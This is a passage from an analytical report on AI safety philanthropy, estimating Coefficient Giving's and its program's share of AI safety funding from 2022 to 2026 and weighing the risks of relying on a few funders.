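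Coefficient Giving says it is moving faster because very powerful AI may arrive within a few years. It also expects new donors to enter the field and wants organizations to be ready to use their money. Because hiring and planning take time, it considers money now more valuable than the same amount in two years. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The first grant for Tsimerman's institute took 12 days from the first conversation.

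Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its growth. In a May 2026 hiring post, it estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Zabel's team of four committed $60 million in 2021, or $15 million per person. Coefficient Giving had closed a request for proposals because its staff were busy finding founders for new organizations, and it extended the deadline for job applications because too few people had applied.

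One commenter doubted that a lack of grantmakers could be holding back so much money, and named five organizations, including MATS, that could each use another $10 million. The commenter also pointed out that another AI safety funder moves millions of dollars by hiring people for a month or two. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some of its grantees want money from other funders, that further money for a good group may fall below the bar, and that staff can't re-examine every grantee every few months. The grantmaker added that most of their team's new staff time would probably go into finding gaps and recruiting founders, which takes much longer than answering applications. So the shortage of grantmakers is real, but it partly results from the kind of grantmaking Coefficient Giving has chosen to do.

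## The program's share of AI safety funding

In 2025 the program probably supplied between 15% and 26% of the philanthropic money for AI safety that outsiders can trace. Coefficient Giving as a whole supplied about 72%. Both shares are much smaller if governments and AI companies also count as funders.

The program's share of AI safety funding depends on how much of its money is counted, since some of its grants support biosecurity or effective altruism in general. It also depends on whether the total covers only philanthropy or also includes government institutes and the safety teams that AI companies fund themselves. The earliest counts left the program out almost entirely.

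### Counts of research funding

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) adds up AI safety grants from the main funders' databases. Its January 2025 update puts Open Philanthropy's grants at about $336 million in total, including $46 million in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million in 2023, and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4.3 million, so Open Philanthropy supplied about 57% of the three funders' total that year.

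McAleese defines AI safety as research and lists effective altruism community growth, the program's old category, as a separate cause. McAleese's AI safety total includes a few field-building grants, such as $245,000 for MATS, but excludes most of the program's grants. The program gave an estimated $80 million in 2023, about as much as the AI safety grants of all three funds together, so counting it in full would roughly double the total and make the program's share about half.

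He also estimated spending from outside these funds, including $32 million a year that four AI companies spent on their own safety teams and $11 million for academic research in 2023. Including all of these sources lowers Open Philanthropy's share for 2023 from 57% to about 32%.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, from October 2024, also leaves out the program. It covers grants labelled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", except policy grants, and sorts them mostly by their names. Excluding tests and benchmarks for AI models, funding fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. Total technical funding fell much less, because benchmarks made up 68% of the $28 million recorded for 2024. That total didn't cover the full year, and Berger later put technical research for 2024 at roughly $50 million.

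The program's spending fell by only about a third in 2023 and probably recovered in 2024, so its share of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding likely rose while technical research grants were shrinking.

### Did governments overtake philanthropy?

A July 2026 history of the field concludes that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. It lists $339 million from eight government bodies and programs, most of it from 2023 onward. The largest amounts are $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and $74 million for a program at ARIA, a British research funding agency.

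The crossover probably comes from missing data, although governments did become important funders around then. The grants the author lists from all funders for 2024 to mid-2026 total about $335 million, less than Coefficient Giving's public grants for 2025 alone, which total $409 million. The author also counts some multi-year government budgets in full, such as Canada's five-year budget.

The program's share can't be calculated from the history either. The history's largest category, field-building, totals $326 million, but it includes the British government's AI taskforce, which is very different from a fellowship or a student group.

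### Coefficient Giving's share in 2025

The *AI safety funder bulletin* is the best source for a single recent year. It lists what each major funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The totals and shares below are calculated from its November 2026 edition.

| Funder ($ millions) | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
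| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72%** | **54%** |

Double counting barely affects the 2025 column. BlueDot made no grants that year, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund sent only $1.75 million through Manifund, one of the smaller funders.

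Some other problems matter more. The $409 million includes $85 million from the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund, which also supports work unrelated to AI. Leaving that fund out lowers the share to 67%. The bulletin has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which says it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If Astralis deployed $30 million in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share would be 69%. The bulletin also has no row for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that makes AI safety grants and received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021.

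Including Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants would raise its share. The commenter on Rubens's data suggested that the public list may be missing up to half of Coefficient Giving's money. If it is missing half, the share would be 84%.

In an October 2026 map of AI safety funding, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of the AI safety movement, attributed 71% of $2.879 billion to Coefficient Giving. The total is too large to be a single year's giving, and it includes projections. If she projects about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving in 2026, as in the bulletin, that year makes up nearly half of the $2.04 billion she attributed to it. Her 71% therefore doesn't confirm the 72% for 2025.

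### The program's own share

Bergal's figure of over $150 million gives the top of the range for 2025. If all of it counts as AI safety funding, the program supplied 26% of the $566 million.

The low estimate counts $75 million as AI funding, since "mostly focused on AI" should mean that at least half of the money was for AI. The fund totals point to a similar amount. If the program recommended all $85 million of the Opportunities fund's grants, and none of them helped AI safety, $65 million of its money would remain for AI. Some of those grants surely did help, so $75 million seems a reasonable minimum. Subtracting the other $75 million from the total leaves $491 million, which makes the program's share 15%.

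Bergal probably counted grants that aren't in the public list. If the list is missing half of Coefficient Giving's money, the program's share is only 8–15%.

Climate philanthropy offers a rough way to check this share. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate giving at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimates that this was about 20 times philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024, which implies $450–750 million for AI safety. The program's estimated $90–120 million in 2024 would be 12–27% of that, close to the range for 2025. But the midpoint of the implied AI safety total, $600 million, is more than the bulletin's total for 2025, even though several large funders gave more that year than in 2024. Either the bulletin leaves out a lot of money or the climate comparison is very imprecise.

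The estimate for 2022 is much weaker. Known AI safety funding outside the program came to about $122 million: $62 million in Open Philanthropy's technical grants, $10 million for governance, $32 million from the FTX Future Fund and $18 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Other funders gave about $71 million for building the effective altruism movement, which has to be counted if the program's similar grants are. If all these grants are included, the program's $80–120 million is 29–38% of the total. If only a quarter of the movement-building money, including the program's, was for AI, the program's share is 13–18%. The quarter is a guess, meant to reflect how many of the program's large 2022 grants went to general effective altruism projects. Some FTX grants may also appear in both totals.

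Including government and company money lowers all of these shares. The $339 million in government money, spread over 2023–2025, is about $113 million a year. For companies, the only published estimate seems to be McAleese's $32 million, which assumed that Anthropic had 164 employees. That is surely far too low for 2025, so the table uses both $32 million and $320 million for that year. For 2022 it adds $32 million for companies and nothing for governments.

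| What counts (estimates) | Share of philanthropy | Share with governments and companies |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | 72% | 41–58% |
| The program, 2025, all grants | 26% | 15–21% |
| The program, 2025, half of its grants | 15% | 8–12% |
| The program, 2022, all grants | 29–38% | 26–35% |
| The program, 2022, a quarter of its grants | 13–18% | 10–15% |

These ranges overlap too much to show whether the program's share rose or fell between 2022 and 2025.

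Philanthropic funding alone is probably the more useful comparison for a nonprofit looking for money, because nonprofits can't apply for a company's internal research budget. The wider total is better for judging how much the world spends on AI safety.

### The case against relying on one funder

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, argue that a movement with a few wealthy donors is exposed to whatever happens to them, and give Sam Bankman-Fried as the example. A funder can also cause trouble without collapsing, as Open Philanthropy did when its pause in late 2022 held up most of its new grants in the field at once.

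Open Philanthropy's dominance could also make the field too uniform. Campos and Schiff write that its money allowed it "to express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels". Grantmakers in this field get little feedback on whether their strategy is working, so a mistaken view can last a long time, and it does more damage when it guides most of the funding. The chapter also cites a complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", but attributes the uniformity partly to the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clearer reasoning. That culture predates Open Philanthropy's AI grants, so having more funders wouldn't necessarily change it.

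The worry about uniformity seems stronger for the program than its 15–26% share suggests, because it pays for the courses, fellowships and career advice that many people use before deciding what to work on. A mistake at that stage could affect research that other funders later pay for.

The concentration of funding has also become a political issue. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured. She had traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. But a funder's large share doesn't show that its grants changed public opinion.

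### Coefficient Giving's reply

Coefficient Giving accepts much of the criticism. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, it said that it and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and that other funders could correct the pair's blind spots. It gave its own slowness on technical safety research as an example, and said it was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had been funding some of that work in the meantime.

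Coefficient Giving also explained why another donor's dollar can be worth more than one from Good Ventures. Good Ventures declines to fund some strong opportunities, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Many grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from one source. If a group limits Good Ventures to about half of its budget, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving estimates that the grants it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It was recruiting donors when it wrote this, so the estimate deserves some caution, but the reasons for it are plausible.

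By October 2025 its staff were advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and had occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar. In October 2026 it appointed Joe Huston to lead its partnerships team and expand its advice to major philanthropists.

This should make grantees less dependent on Good Ventures' money. It does less to address Coefficient Giving's blind spots, because donors who follow its advice still rely on its judgment. Independent advisers such as Longview do more to address those.

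Moskovitz also funds grants that other people choose. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, he is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, for which the fund's own recommenders assess the applications. In September 2026 the program's funding for career changes moved to BlueDot, which now makes those decisions but depends heavily on the program.

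### How 2026 could change the shares

If every funder gives the amount forecast in the bulletin, Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 72% to 54% in 2026. Its giving would more than double, but the other funders' combined giving would grow faster, from $157 million to $852 million.

More than half of that increase comes from two uncertain figures. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but had not published a list of them by November. Its program also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so part of the expected $250 million may not count as AI safety funding. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. If the foundation gives only $130 million and Longview gives $60 million, as it did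 in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share will be 63%.

If the program gives $150 million again in 2026, its share of AI safety funding will be about 8%, counting all its grants. To keep its 2025 share of 26%, it would have to give about $490 million.

A much larger change could follow if people who became rich from AI start donating heavily. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has since gone public. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Berger's figure covers all causes, but 1% of it would be $400 million a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving's public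 grants in 2025.

New donors of this kind would make the field less dependent on Good Ventures but more dependent on AI companies. Stan argues that funding for independent scrutiny of those companies is coming to depend on their valuations. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are already heavily exposed to AI investments too, so a crash could hit most of the field's large funders at once. A commenter on his draft thought this might matter less than it seems, because safety funding could be worth much less if AI stalled.
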